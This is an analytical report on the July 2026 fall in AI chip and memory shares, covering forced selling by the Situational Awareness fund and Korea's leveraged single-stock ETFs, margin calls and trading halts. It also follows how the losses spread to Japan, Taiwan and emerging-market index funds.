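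De-grossing helps to explain why software shares often rose in July on days when chip shares fell. Many hedge funds own some shares and short others, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. A fund that wants to reduce its risk has to undo both sides, so it sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted. A popular bet in early 2026 was to own chipmakers and short software companies. Funds that closed this bet would have pushed chip shares down and software shares up, just as a rotation from chips into software would, even if they had no new opinion about either.

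### The fund that had to sell

A fall in share prices can force a fund that has borrowed to buy shares to sell some of them. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares, so its holdings are four times its own money. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $360. The fund still owes $300, so only $60 of its own money is left and its holdings are now six times that. To get back to four times, it must sell $120 of shares, a third of what it has left. A fall of 25% from the purchase price would wipe out the fund's own money. Before that happens, lenders issue a margin call, which is a demand that the fund put up more cash or sell shares.

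This is roughly what happened to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded in 2024. It had reportedly gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and had at one time borrowed enough to hold positions worth almost four times its own money. CNBC put its size at $24 billion, while others reported $45 billion at the start of July. Faber (2026) reported for CNBC, in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, that the fund lost money both on the memory and AI infrastructure shares it owned and on its short positions in software companies such as Adobe. Sandisk, Micron, Nebius and CoreWeave, its largest holdings in the spring, had each fallen more than 35% in July.

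On July 24 Aschenbrenner was still inviting his investors to put in more money on August 1. By July 30 he had sold most of his fund's listed shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund. Citadel took the part of the portfolio that the fund had financed with borrowed money, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). 张 reports that Citadel paid at least 10% less than the market price for a portfolio of about $16 billion.

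Semafor compared the episode to the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm whose concentrated, debt-financed bets left its lenders with heavy losses. This time a single buyer took the shares before the banks had to dump them on the market.

The closest thing to an experiment that month came when the forced seller disappeared overnight and the shares it had owned jumped. On July 30, CoreWeave rose 21.5% and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy rose 26.5%, about as much as Sandisk. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, called it a relief rally and found it quite understandable, since the balance of buyers and sellers in those stocks had immediately improved.

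Microsoft had reported strong results the evening before, which may also explain some of the gains. But Nvidia sells directly to Microsoft and its rivals, so good news about their spending should have helped it at least as much as any other company, yet it rose far less than the fund's holdings. The pattern of gains seems to match the fund's portfolio better than a list of Microsoft's suppliers. This isn't conclusive, because shares that have fallen furthest tend to rebound most.

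One fund can't explain the whole sell-off. A Nasdaq index of global chip stocks had lost $3 trillion of market value by that week's low, and the portfolio Citadel bought was worth about half a percent of that. The fund could still have had an outsized effect, because traders who learn that someone will be forced to sell can sell first and buy back later at a lower price. Mike Zigmont of Visdom Investment Group said some traders find out early in such cases. Nobody has shown how much of this happened in July. Fortune (2026) reported that US regulators sent subpoenas to Wall Street banks in August about the fund's trading, though such inquiries often lead to nothing.

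Investors badly wanted an explanation, which is a reason to be more suspicious of the forced-selling story. Max Kettner, a strategist at HSBC, said that investors had spent three weeks wondering who was behind the second stage of the fall, and could now move on. Margin calls also happen only after prices fall, so forced selling can deepen a decline but can't start it.

### How well each cause fits

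The table ranks the causes of the fall in chip shares, with the best supported first.

| Cause | Timing | Which shares moved |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded positions and forced selling | Strong for late July; Goldman's data show selling from early June | Strong: popular holdings fell most, and the fund's own shares jumped once it had sold |
| Profit-taking | Fits the weeks after the record, but would fit many other dates too | Strong: the biggest winners became the biggest losers |
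| CXMT | Fits July 27 and 28 only | Mixed: memory fell, but Sandisk fell more than Micron |
| Interest rates and oil | Fits July 17 and 29 | Weak for chips, good for the broad market on those two days |
| TSMC's results | Two days at most | Weak: equipment makers should have gained |
| Kimi K3 | One day, less than 5% of the fall | Weak: memory shares rose for most of that day |

The top two explanations are hard to tell apart, because both predict that the most popular shares will fall furthest. They differ in whether sellers had a choice. Most sellers probably had one in early July, since hedge funds were still near their maximum exposure to AI, but by the last week of the month some were being forced to sell.

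The early losses are the least explained part of the fall. Profit-taking describes what the sellers did but doesn't explain why they changed their minds. Many had been growing uneasy about whether AI spending would ever be profitable, and about arrangements such as Nvidia's financing of its customer OpenAI. Because this unease had no specific starting date, the timing of price moves can neither confirm nor rule it out as a cause.

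## Why did Seoul fall so much further than New York?

On July 30 the Kospi closed at 5,593.56, going by the next day's opening figures in Money Today (2026). That was 38.6% below its record close of June 22. At their lowest closes, the S&P 500 had lost 3% to 4% and the Philadelphia chip index about 29%.

Seoul fell further mostly because two memory-chip makers account for more than half of the Kospi, and memory shares collapsed in New York too. Funds that double a share's daily return then made the swings in Seoul larger. Margin calls involved surprisingly little money, though they got a lot of the blame.

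### The worst days

On July 7 Samsung Electronics published a record profit estimate for April to June, well above the 84.6 trillion won that analysts expected, according to the Korean business newspaper Edaily. Its shares still fell 6.92%. The Kospi dropped more than 8% during the day, triggering a market-wide trading halt, and closed down 4.91%, according to Financial News' *KOSPI's 'Black Tuesday'... Samsung Electronics Falls 4.9% Despite Record-Breaking Earnings* (2026). Many investors suspected that profits had peaked.

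July 13 was the first trading day in Seoul after SK Hynix's US share sale. A Korean broker warned that morning that SK Hynix's profit might miss forecasts, and the Kospi lost 8.95%, according to Lee's *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off* (2026).

The worst two-day run came at the end of the month. The Kospi fell 10.84% on July 28, the day after CXMT's debut in Shanghai. On July 29 SK Hynix reported an operating profit of 60.5 trillion won, a record but less than analysts had forecast. On its call with analysts, the company said little about returning money to shareholders or prices in its long-term contracts, and it raised its capital spending to at least $31 billion, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean stocks tumble a second day, sparking trading suspension* (2026). Higher spending would also end the memory shortage sooner. SK Hynix's shares fell almost 20% before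 recovering about half of the loss.

| Date | Kospi close | Kospi | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 7 | 7,656.31 | -4.91% | -6.92% | -6.06% |
| July 13 | 6,806.93 | -8.95% | -10.70% | -15.37% |
| July 28 | 6,023.63 | -10.84% | -13.39% | -14.65% |
| July 29 | 5,663.24 | -5.98% | -5.23% | -9.61% |
| July 30 | 5,593.56 | -1.23% | -0.72% | -5.64% |
| July 31 | 6,595.45 | +17.91% | +26.81% | +29.95% |

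The index fell 10.84% on July 28 and 5.98% on July 29, for a combined loss of 16.2%. At its July 29 low of 5,262.77, it was down 22% over the two days.

On July 31 the Kospi had its largest one-day gain ever, beating the record of 11.95% set in October 2008. Lee reports in *KOSPI rockets 18% in record-breaking rally* (2026) that strong results from Microsoft and Amazon had eased fears about demand for chips. Even after the rally, the index was 2.4% below its July 27 close and down 22% for the month.

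### Two companies, half an index

Estimates of the combined weight of Samsung and SK Hynix in the Kospi range from about half to more than 60%. The two stocks fell by an average of 14% on July 28. If their combined weight was 55% that day, they took about 7.7 percentage points off the index, or 71% of its fall. They would account for 65% of the fall at a weight of 50%, and 78% at a weight of 60%.

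American memory makers fell about as much as Korean ones in July. SK Hynix lost about 47% and Samsung about 37% between the end of June and July 29, calculated from the monthly losses in Lee and Cha's *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (2026). Over the same period, Sandisk lost more than 53% and Micron more than 35%. If Micron and Sandisk had made up half of the S&P 500, its losses in July would have been similar to the Kospi's.

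This comparison is imperfect because Seoul closes before New York opens. Forced selling in Seoul could have caused part of Micron's and Sandisk's losses a few hours later.

With so much of its weight in memory chips, the Kospi also depends on how long the memory shortage lasts. JPMorgan calculated in late July that investors were pricing shares as if memory prices would start returning to their pre-AI levels in early 2027, and that each further year at current prices would add about $150 billion of value, according to Wallstreetcn's *Has Deleveraging in the Korean Stock Market Completed?* (2026). The Kospi then traded at five times expected profit, compared with 20 for the S&P 500 at the end of June. As with Micron, the low ratio means the shares are cheap only if the profits last.

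Concentration is only part of the explanation, because the rest of the Korean market also did badly. The Kospi had lost 34% in July by the 30th. Samsung and SK Hynix, which made up 55% of the index, account for about 24 points of that, so the other shares fell by roughly 22%.

Some of those shares are indirect bets on the chipmakers. SK Square's main asset is its stake in SK Hynix, and Samsung Life Insurance owns a large stake in Samsung Electronics. On July 29, SK Square fell 8.11% and Samsung Life fell 6.84%, according to Money Today's *"All ants will die," screams erupt... unprecedented two-day consecutive 'circuit breaker'* (2026). But Hyundai Motor and the drug manufacturer Samsung Biologics fell too. A loss of a fifth in one month across industries from cars to drugs needs further explanation, and the obvious candidate is borrowed money.

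### Funds that must sell when prices fall

A leveraged ETF is an exchange-traded fund that aims to deliver a multiple of an asset's daily return. On May 27 the Korea Exchange listed 16 funds, each tied to a single stock, either Samsung Electronics or SK Hynix. Fourteen aimed for twice the stock's daily return, and two were inverse funds, which gain when the stock falls.

To double a share's daily return, a fund with $100 needs $200 of exposure, meaning the shares themselves or contracts that rise and fall with them. If the share falls 10%, the exposure shrinks to $180 and the fund loses $20, leaving it with $80. It then needs only $160 of exposure for the next day, so it sells $20 worth.

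The general rule takes a few lines. Call the fund's assets A, its multiple L and the share's return that day r.

- The fund starts the day with exposure of LA, which becomes LA(1 + r).
- Its assets become A(1 + Lr).
- For the next day it needs exposure of L times its new assets, or LA(1 + Lr).
- It must therefore trade the difference, LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r), which simplifies to L(L − 1)Ar.

A fund with a multiple of two has to trade 2Ar, buying when r is positive and selling when r is negative. An inverse fund with a multiple of −1 also has to trade 2Ar in the same direction, so inverse funds add to the pressure instead of canceling it.

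Funds tied to SK Hynix reportedly held $23 billion at their peak. A 10% fall in the share price would then have forced them to sell $4.6 billion of shares (2 × $23 billion × 10%). On June 5, when SK Hynix fell 9.9%, the funds held 21.5 trillion won and had to sell 4.3 trillion won of the shares, according to *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026), a paper on how other traders exploit these funds.

That was only 0.3% of SK Hynix's market value, but few of a company's shares change hands on any one day. Goldman Sachs estimated that a 5% move would force leveraged funds on Korean shares to make about $4.7 billion of trades, equal to 13% of the Korean market's average daily turnover, according to the broker XTB. *The Loop-Gain Matrix* (2026), another paper on the Korean funds, notes that they rebalance in the same ten-minute auction at the end of the day. When prices are falling, other traders can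 calculate by mid-afternoon roughly how much the funds will have to sell, and can sell first.

### How large were the funds?

The $23 billion total for SK Hynix funds comes from a Goldman Sachs chart reproduced in 金融界's *韩国股市被杠杆ETF反噬* (2026), along with a peak of $8 billion for Samsung funds. The article implies that all this money was in the funds launched in Seoul in May. The SK Hynix total is well supported, but most of the money was not in those funds.

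One Hong Kong fund that doubles SK Hynix's daily return held $16.8 billion on June 23, according to China Daily's *SK Hynix ETF's assets soar to $17b, biggest in Hong Kong* (2026). The Seoul-listed funds for SK Hynix and Samsung together peaked at 17.6 trillion won ($11 billion to $12 billion), according to *Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea* (2026). *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* puts the worldwide peak for SK Hynix at 37.5 trillion won, about $24 billion, which is close to Goldman's figure. For Samsung it gives only 6.6 trillion won, a little over half of Goldman's $8 billion, so the Samsung figure is less certain.

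Some published totals were larger because they included funds that track the whole Korean index. Goldman Sachs put leveraged funds on Korean shares at $53 billion on June 22 and between $15 billion and $16 billion in late July, according to Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs Dissects the Collapse of South Korean Leveraged ETFs* (2026). JPMorgan's equivalent figures were $50 billion and $17 billion. Both sets of figures are second-hand, from a Chinese financial news site, but they are similar. JPMorgan's conclusion is easier to trace. Lee reports that Mixo Das, the bank's Asia equity strategist, wrote on July 31 that selling by leveraged ETFs was effectively complete.

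The funds' shrinkage limits how much of the final falls they can explain. HSBC estimated that the single-stock funds held about $10 billion in late July, a third of their peak. At that size, the 14% average fall on July 28 would have made them sell about $2.8 billion of shares, compared with $8.7 billion at their peak.

Still, $2.8 billion was not much less than foreign investors' net sales of $3.4 billion that day. The funds' assets had fallen by 70%, but their weight in the market had only roughly halved, because the market had shrunk as well. Goldman's figure for leveraged exposure fell from 3.2% to about 1.5% of the Korean shares available for trading.

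### What the funds did to prices

The best estimate for a single day comes from a Goldman Sachs report described in *Why Is the KOSPI (Korea Composite Stock Price Index) So Volatile?* (Seo, 2026). On July 13 Korean institutions sold a net $1.5 billion of shares, and Goldman attributed 62% of that (about $930 million) to leveraged ETFs. Foreigners sold another $1.13 billion. The ETFs therefore accounted for about 35% of the two groups' combined net selling, and possibly more, since the foreign total may include trades for the Hong Kong fund.

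AMRO, a research office that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, found mixed evidence on whether leveraged ETFs make markets more volatile. One objection to the claim that they do is that investors tend to buy these funds after prices fall. Each dollar they put into a fund with a multiple of two makes it buy two dollars of exposure, which offsets some of its forced selling.

In Korea the offset was large for a while. Investors put between $8 billion and $9 billion into leveraged funds from June 22 to July 15, according to Goldman, which required the funds to make $16 billion to $18 billion of purchases. Then investors lost confidence and withdrew about $2 billion over the next two weeks, which required about $4 billion of sales. So the funds were at their largest when inflows were softening the fall in prices. By late July the funds were much smaller, but investors were taking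 money out.

The Korean market was also unusually volatile before May 27, with two trading halts in the spring. The Bank of Korea nevertheless concluded in September that the rush into leveraged ETFs had widened the swings in share prices (한, 2026, *한은 "레버리지 ETF 투자 급증, 주가 변동성 확대"*).

The funds seem to have affected the size of the daily swings more than where prices ended up. *The Loop-Gain Matrix* describes the price pattern as repeated overshooting and reversal rather than a one-way crash. The record rise on July 31 fits that description. If the single-stock funds still held $8 billion that morning, a 28% rise in the two shares would have made them buy about $4.5 billion of shares, nearly as much as foreigners' net purchases of $5.06 billion.

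Swings like these cost the funds' holders a lot of money. Suppose a share falls 15% one day and rises 17.6% the next, which returns it to its starting price. A fund that doubles the share's daily moves falls 30% and then gains 35.3%, which leaves it down 5.3%. The largest Korean fund lost most of its value in this way, even though SK Hynix's shares were still far above their January price.

### Margin calls

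Many Koreans had also borrowed from their brokers to buy shares. Suppose an investor puts up 10 million won, borrows another 10 million and buys 20 million won of SK Hynix shares. The broker requires the shares to be worth at least 140% of the loan, so they can fall 30%, to 14 million won, before the broker asks for more money. SK Hynix fell almost exactly that far between the end of June and July 13.

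If the shares fall 35%, they are worth 13 million won, and only 3 million won of the investor's own money is left. To get back to 140%, the investor must either add 1 million won in cash or sell 2.5 million won of shares to repay part of the loan. Otherwise, the broker can sell the shares at the close on the second trading day after the shortfall, according to Financial News (2026).

The daily figures for forced sales show that two-day delay. Forced sales jumped from 29 billion won on July 8 to 142 billion won on July 9, two trading days after the fall of July 7. They rose again to 103.7 billion won on July 30 and 122 billion won on July 31, two trading days after the falls of July 28 and 29. Investors whose brokers sold their shares on July 30 missed the best day in the Kospi's history.

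But these are small amounts. Goldman's estimate of ETF trades implies that a typical day's turnover in Korean shares was more than 50 trillion won, so even the 142 billion won of July 9 was less than 0.3% of it. *The Stock Market Is Scary* (Kwon, 2026) puts forced sales for the whole of July at 992.7 billion won. That was less than June's 1.12 trillion won, and about a fifth of what foreigners sold on July 28 alone.

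Total margin loans fell much more, from a record 38.6 trillion won on June 24 to 28.9 trillion on July 31 and 27.4 trillion on August 3. July's forced sales equaled only about a tenth of the drop to July 31, so most borrowers must have repaid by choice, many presumably by selling shares before their brokers could. Fear of margin calls may have moved prices more than the calls themselves, though nobody has measured this.

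JPMorgan and HSBC disagreed at the end of July about how dangerous the remaining loans were. JPMorgan considered the risk fairly controllable, because the loans had shrunk relative to the market's value and investors still had cash and gains elsewhere. At their peak, the loans equaled about half a percent of the market's value of 8,000 trillion won. HSBC pointed out that the loans were down only about 15% from their peak and expected more selling. HSBC was right that borrowers would cut back further, which they did within a week. But more than 3 trillion won of the reduction came on July 31, when prices were soaring, so it did little harm.

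In addition to margin loans, investors borrowed against shares they already owned. These loans averaged 26 trillion won in the second quarter, according to Financial News' *The Aftermath of 62 Trillion Won in Margin Investing* (2026). The Bank of Korea raised its interest rate to 2.75% on July 16, when long-term margin loans already cost about 9% a year.

### How many times did trading stop?

A circuit breaker automatically halts trading after an index falls by a set percentage. In Seoul, one is triggered when the index stays more than 8%, 15% or 20% below the previous close for a minute. The first two thresholds stop trading for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction at a single price, and the third closes the market for the day, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

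The Korea Exchange halted trading in Kospi shares nine times in the first seven months of 2026. The first halt came on March 4 and the second later in the spring, during the war with Iran. The others were on June 8, 23 and 26 and July 7, 13, 28 and 29. Edaily counts the July 29 halt as the ninth of the year and the fifteenth ever, which means there were only six from 2000 to 2025.

Reports differ on the number of trading halts because some outlets miscounted. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) called the July 28 halt the seventh of the year, but the seventh was on July 13. 金融界 correctly called the July 28 halt the eighth but wrote that there had been 11 before 2026, when 11 was actually the all-time total as of June 26.

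The halts did not reliably stop the selling. On July 28 the Kospi closed about 3% below the level at which trading had been halted. On July 29 trading stopped with the index at 5,531.56. After trading resumed, the index fell another 5% before recovering to close above that level. The Kospi had risen the next day after nine of the first 12 halts, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026), but after the July 7 halt it lost another 5.4%.

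The exchange also uses a milder brake, called a sidecar, which briefly restricts computer-driven trading after a sharp move in either direction. It had used the sidecar 43 times by July 29, including 20 times after sharp rises. One would expect frequent sharp moves in both directions if many traders had to buy when prices rose and sell when they fell.

### Who sold, and who bought

Foreign investors had been selling Korean shares all year. Their net sales exceeded $110 billion, about 90% of it in memory companies, according to a JPMorgan report in Financial News (2026). Some of this selling happened because Samsung and SK Hynix had grown so large in a widely used emerging-markets index that they exceeded limits on their weights, and funds had to trim them even if they weren't pessimistic about the companies. This kind of selling happens as prices rise and eases when they fall, so it can't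 explain July's drop, but it helps explain who owned the shares at the peak.

Individual Korean investors bought about 78 trillion won of Kospi shares in May and June and kept buying for most of July. When foreigners sold 4.98 trillion won of shares on July 28, individuals bought 4.32 trillion won of them, according to Lee.

Lee's *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off* (2026) reports that individuals sold a net 2.93 trillion won the next day, July 29, while Money Today puts the figure at 1.98 trillion. By either count, they sold more than foreigners did, and Korean institutions were the buyers. On July 31, individuals sold another 8.25 trillion won as the market rallied, while foreigners bought 7.22 trillion. As a group, individuals had bought heavily just before the peak and sold heavily within two days of the low.

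Citibank estimated in late July that Korean individuals had lost about 56 trillion won, or $39 billion, on leveraged products, according to OTP Bank's *Forty Days of Madness on the South Korean Stock Market*. Goldman's figures for leveraged funds imply a similar loss of around $44 billion, because the funds' assets fell by about $37 billion even though investors added a net $6 billion to $7 billion. People outside Korea bore some of that loss. Kim Han-kyung, a Seoul resident who had bought her first Korean shares in May, told Lee and Cha that her rule now was not to invest in the Korean stock market.

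### The government's response

The Korean authorities had approved the single-stock funds to bring Korean investors' money back from abroad. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026) explains that Koreans were already buying similar funds in Hong Kong, where they had weaker protection. The new funds attracted far too much money because they launched near the top of a memory-chip boom.

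The head of South Korea's financial regulator admitted in June that it had approved the funds too hastily. The Bank of Korea warned on July 5 that the funds could amplify market swings, according to Lee's *BOK joins warnings over Samsung, SK hynix leveraged ETFs* (2026). Ten days later President Lee Jae Myung, who had campaigned on higher share prices, told the authorities to act quickly, as Park reports in *President orders swift measures on risks of single-stock leveraged ETFs* (2026).

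On July 16 the commission suspended new listings of single-stock leveraged funds and banned advertising for existing ones. It also raised the deposit required to buy these funds from 10 million won to 30 million won, all of it in cash, and applied the rule to Korean investors buying them abroad. The higher deposit was due to take effect in August, but the authorities brought it forward to July 31. Buyers would also need three hours of training instead of two.

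After the second day of heavy losses, Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol apologized to parliament for the funds. Hunter, Wee and Lee report in *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records* that his ministry promised further curbs that evening, including higher trading costs and a limit on the share of a person's total investments that could be in the funds, perhaps 20%.

Nearly all of these measures aim to reduce demand for the funds. None changes the rule that makes a fund sell 2Ar at the close, though AMRO suggested spreading those trades over a longer period. Demand proved hard to reduce. In early August, after the higher deposit took effect, two leveraged SK Hynix funds took in $3.45 billion and the two biggest Samsung funds nearly $2 billion, according to The Standard's *South Korean chip funds drew US10 billion in leveraged ETF flows*.

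In October, parliament was still trying to find out who had decided to rush the funds to market. Lee Chan-jin, governor of the Financial Supervisory Service, which reviewed the funds, said his agency had hurried to meet the commission's timetable (Jun, 2026, *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered*). Nobody had explained why the commission set that timetable.

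## How did the selling reach Japan, Taiwan, Europe and emerging markets?

Tokyo's losses, like New York's, were concentrated in a small part of the market. The Nikkei 225, Japan's best-known share index, set a record close of 72,366.34 on June 25, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Nikkei ends at record high on AI, tech gains* (2026). By July 29 it had fallen 15.1%, while the Topix, which covers far more of the Tokyo market, had fallen 1.1% over the same period.

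| Date | Nikkei close | Since June 25 | Topix close | Since June 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 25 | 72,366.34 | | 4,016.47 | |
| July 17 | 64,141.12 | -11.4% | 3,919.21 | -2.4% |
| July 28 | 62,364.92 | -13.8% | 3,963.59 | -1.3% |
| July 29 | 61,434.19 | -15.1% | 3,974.03 | -1.1% |

The World Socialist Web Site put the Nikkei almost 15% below its all-time high on July 28. That slightly overstates the fall in closing prices but matches prices during trading. *日経平均は大幅反落、一時6万2000円割れ ＡＩ・半導体株が下げ主導*, a Reuters report by Hamada, gives an all-time high of 72,831.73 and a low that day of 61,923.60, a drop of 15.0%.

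The two indexes differ so much because the Nikkei gives more weight to shares with higher prices, regardless of company size, while the Topix weights companies by market value. If an index averages two shares priced at 50,000 yen and 2,000 yen, a 10% fall in the first lowers the average by 9.6%, even if the second company is worth ten times as much.

Japanese chip shares were very expensive by June. On July 29 the Nikkei fell 931 points, while the Topix rose. Two companies, the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron and the technology investor SoftBank Group, accounted for about 880 points of the Nikkei's fall, according to News On Japan's *Nikkei Falls Again as AI Selling Offsets Broader Market Recovery*.

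### Kioxia's fall

Kioxia, like Sandisk, makes NAND memory, and the two companies share factories in Japan. Kioxia's shares reached 112,700 yen on June 22, up more than 600% since January, 金融界 reports. That made it more valuable than Toyota and, briefly, the most valuable company in Japan.

Kioxia had lost more than half its value by the end of July. Many reports put its one-month loss at about half, which was right on July 17, when the shares dropped 16.1%. On July 28 they fell 18.3%, the most the exchange's rules allowed. In Tokyo a share priced between 50,000 and 70,000 yen can move by at most 10,000 yen in a day, so Kioxia must have gone from about 54,600 yen to about 44,600, which is 60% below the peak. *33배 잭팟 전망에도 주가 60% 폭락…키옥시아, 대체 왜* (이데일리, 2026) also gives a loss of 60% on July 31, while *Ikuo Mitsui Sees Kioxia Stock Fall 65% After June Peak* (Morgan, 2026) puts it at 65%.

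Kioxia had the added problem that its big shareholders were selling. The investment firm Bain Capital was selling out of the company, which some investors took as a sign that the memory boom was near its top, according to 金融界's *登顶日股仅一个月，铠侠市值较峰值“腰斩”52%* (2026). Kioxia's shares were down 9% on July 24 as news came out that Toshiba had cut its stake to 15%, according to TechNews' *東芝持股降至 15%、NAND Flash 廠鎧俠股價崩 9%* (2026). Many Japanese individuals had also bought Kioxia with borrowed money, so margin calls could make a fall worse, as in Seoul.

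On July 31 Kioxia reported a quarterly net profit more than 45 times that of a year earlier, according to Digital Journal's *Chipmaker Kioxia reports AI-driven 45-fold surge in quarterly net profit* (2026). But investors had expected even more, as they had from SK Hynix two days before. Yugo Tsuboi, chief strategist at Daiwa Securities, had said in mid-July that it was getting hard to bet on profits growing any faster.

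### ASML and Taiwan

Europe's most exposed large company was ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Hamada writes that its shares plunged on July 27 after the news site The Information reported that China had begun producing its own immersion lithography machines. The World Socialist Web Site reports that ASML fell 2.9% in the global sell-off of July 28. The Chinese machines use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology than the extreme ultraviolet light of ASML's most advanced models, so they threatened only part of its business.

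Taiwan's market fell sharply on July 17, the day after TSMC published its results (News On Japan, *Nikkei Enters Correction as Chip Rout Deepens*). But Taiwanese stocks were still up 53% for the year on July 23 (Spiro, 2026, *Emerging markets have a concentration problem*). Korean stocks were up 61%, after more than doubling by their June peak. Taiwan's market held up well because TSMC dominates it, and TSMC's profits had never depended on memory prices. Nvidia held up well for the same reason.

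### A diversified fund with 30% in three companies

Many people own shares in TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix without choosing them, because they hold a fund that tracks the MSCI Emerging Markets index, the main index of shares in developing economies. Many investors buy these funds to spread risk across dozens of industries and countries.

China and India made up half of the index in mid-2025. By the end of June 2026, Taiwan was 27% and South Korea nearly 24%, while China was about 20% and India 11%, Spiro reports. Three companies accounted for most of the Taiwanese and Korean share, based on weights that 金融界 published on July 13.

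| Company | Weight in the index | Effect of a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | about 15% | -4.5 points |
| Samsung Electronics | about 8% | -2.4 points |
| SK Hynix | about 7% | -2.1 points |
| All three | about 30% | -9.0 points |

Each company's effect on the index is its weight multiplied by its return. If all three fall 30% and nothing else moves, the index falls 9%. The other 70% would have to rise by about 13% to offset that.

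The July losses were more lopsided. Samsung fell about 37% and SK Hynix about 47% from the end of June to July 29. At their July 13 weights, those falls would take 6.3% off the index even if TSMC and every other share were unchanged. The actual effect was probably somewhat larger, because both companies had already shrunk by July 13.

On July 28 the MSCI Emerging Markets index was down 3.8% by the afternoon in Asia, according to 每日经济新闻's *MSCI新兴市场指数因芯片股暴跌下跌3.8%* (2026). Korea was then about a fifth of the index, and the Kospi was down about 10%, so Korea accounted for roughly 2 points of the drop. The rest of the index must have fallen by about 2% on average. An investor in a fund tracking the index had by then lost nearly twice as much as one who had left Korea out.

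Index funds spread selling to other countries only when their investors withdraw money. Unlike the leveraged funds in Seoul, they don't have to trade when prices fall, because the weights of the falling shares shrink in the fund as they do in the index. To pay out $100, a fund with about 30% of its money in the three chipmakers sells about $30 of their shares and $70 of everything else it holds, including Indian banks and other companies that have nothing to do with AI.

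The evidence for large withdrawals in early July is weak. 金融界 reported on July 13 that the Avantis Emerging Markets Equity ETF, a $25.4 billion fund whose managers pick shares instead of copying the index, had just had its largest weekly inflow in four months. Large institutions, however, had been selling shares. Jonathan Fortun, an economist at the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, wrote in June that emerging markets were attracting money overall only because bond purchases offset steady share sales. So for most of July, index funds probably passed losses on to their owners more than they spread selling to other markets.

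Many professional managers had cut their holdings before the fall. Their own rules often limit a single company to 5% or 10% of a fund, so they couldn't hold TSMC at its full index weight. If the three fell by 30%, a fund that capped each company at 10% would lose 7.5% instead of 9%. William Lam of the fund manager Invesco had reduced the Samsung holding in one Asian fund by more than 60% since January. He put the money into Korean companies outside technology, but this gave little protection because the rest of the Korean market fell too.

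### How the selling spread

The simplest explanation is that these companies are in the same business. If memory prices fall, Kioxia and Sandisk both earn less, so their shares can fall together even if no fund owns both. This explains Kioxia's fall well, but not that of Tokyo Electron, which sells machines to memory makers. SK Hynix's plan to spend more, announced on July 29, should have been good news for its suppliers, but Tokyo Electron fell that day, as Applied Materials had after TSMC's results.

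The report about Chinese lithography machines doesn't explain the selling in Japan. Tokyo Electron makes equipment for other steps of chip production, yet its shares fell 11% on July 28, according to RYT9's *นิกเกอิปิดดิ่งเกือบ 4% หุ้นชิป-เทคโนโลยีร่วงหนัก* (2026). Ishigane, a fund manager at Mitsubishi UFJ Asset Management, told Reuters that the rise of Chinese competitors had become a pretext for selling. News On Japan describes investors reducing their holdings of US chip shares, Korean memory makers and Japanese equipment suppliers as a single trade.

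The timing on July 28 suggests that the selling reached Tokyo from Seoul. Traders in Tokyo already knew about the previous day's losses in New York when the market opened, yet the Nikkei opened only 0.6% lower. About 85% of its loss came after that, as the Kospi collapsed. The next day the two indexes again moved together throughout trading, and both gave up early gains because SK Hynix's results had disappointed investors, according to RYT9's *นิกเกอิปิดลบต่ำสุดรอบ 2 เดือน จากแรงขายหุ้นชิป* (2026). These movements don't establish whether the fall in Seoul caused the fall in Tokyo or the same investors were selling in both markets.

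Investors may also sell what they can when they can't, or don't want to, sell the shares that caused their losses. July 17 was a rare natural test of this because Seoul's market was closed for a public holiday. Investors in Asia who wanted to cut their holdings of memory shares had to sell in Tokyo, and News On Japan reports that this intensified the selling there. If Kioxia's 16.1% fall was partly due to sellers who would have preferred Seoul, some of it should have reversed once Seoul reopened. Kioxia had in fact regained roughly 15% by July 23, judging by the prices in TechNews. But US chip shares had dropped more than 4% the night before the holiday, so Tokyo shares would have fallen anyway.

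The fall in bank shares is a better sign that investors were selling to cover losses elsewhere, since cheaper memory chips do banks no obvious harm. On July 28 Mitsubishi UFJ fell 3.6%, Sumitomo Mitsui 3.9% and Mizuho 4.9%. Investors bought bank shares back the next day, which suggests that nothing had changed at the banks. But 11 of Tokyo's 33 industry groups, including retailers and airlines, rose on July 28, so any rush to raise cash was fairly selective.

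Currencies seem to have mattered least. A sudden rise in the yen can set off selling outside Japan, because investors borrow yen at low interest rates to buy foreign shares and have to sell them when their debts grow. That happened in August 2024, when the Nikkei fell 12.4% in a day. In July 2026 the yen stayed weak, at about 162 to the dollar on July 17 and 163 on July 29, close to its lowest level in 40 years. Between those dates the Nikkei fell 4.2% in yen and 4.8% in dollars, so the exchange rate added only about half a percentage point to the loss for an investor counting in dollars.

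### Did the money go to China or India?

Some of the money went to China. In the three months to late July, the share of emerging-market funds' money held in China rose by 2.05 percentage points and the share in Korea fell by 1.4 points, 金融界 reports. Price changes also affect these percentages, so not all of the shift came from buying and selling.

In the latest week that 金融界 reported on July 28, foreigners put a net $1.4 billion into Korean shares and took $2.2 billion out of Taiwan, so the weekly figures don't show a simple flight from Korea. Taiwanese shares had fallen less than Korean ones, so investors still had large profits to take there. But one week is weak evidence, and foreigners sold $3.4 billion of Korean shares on July 28 alone.

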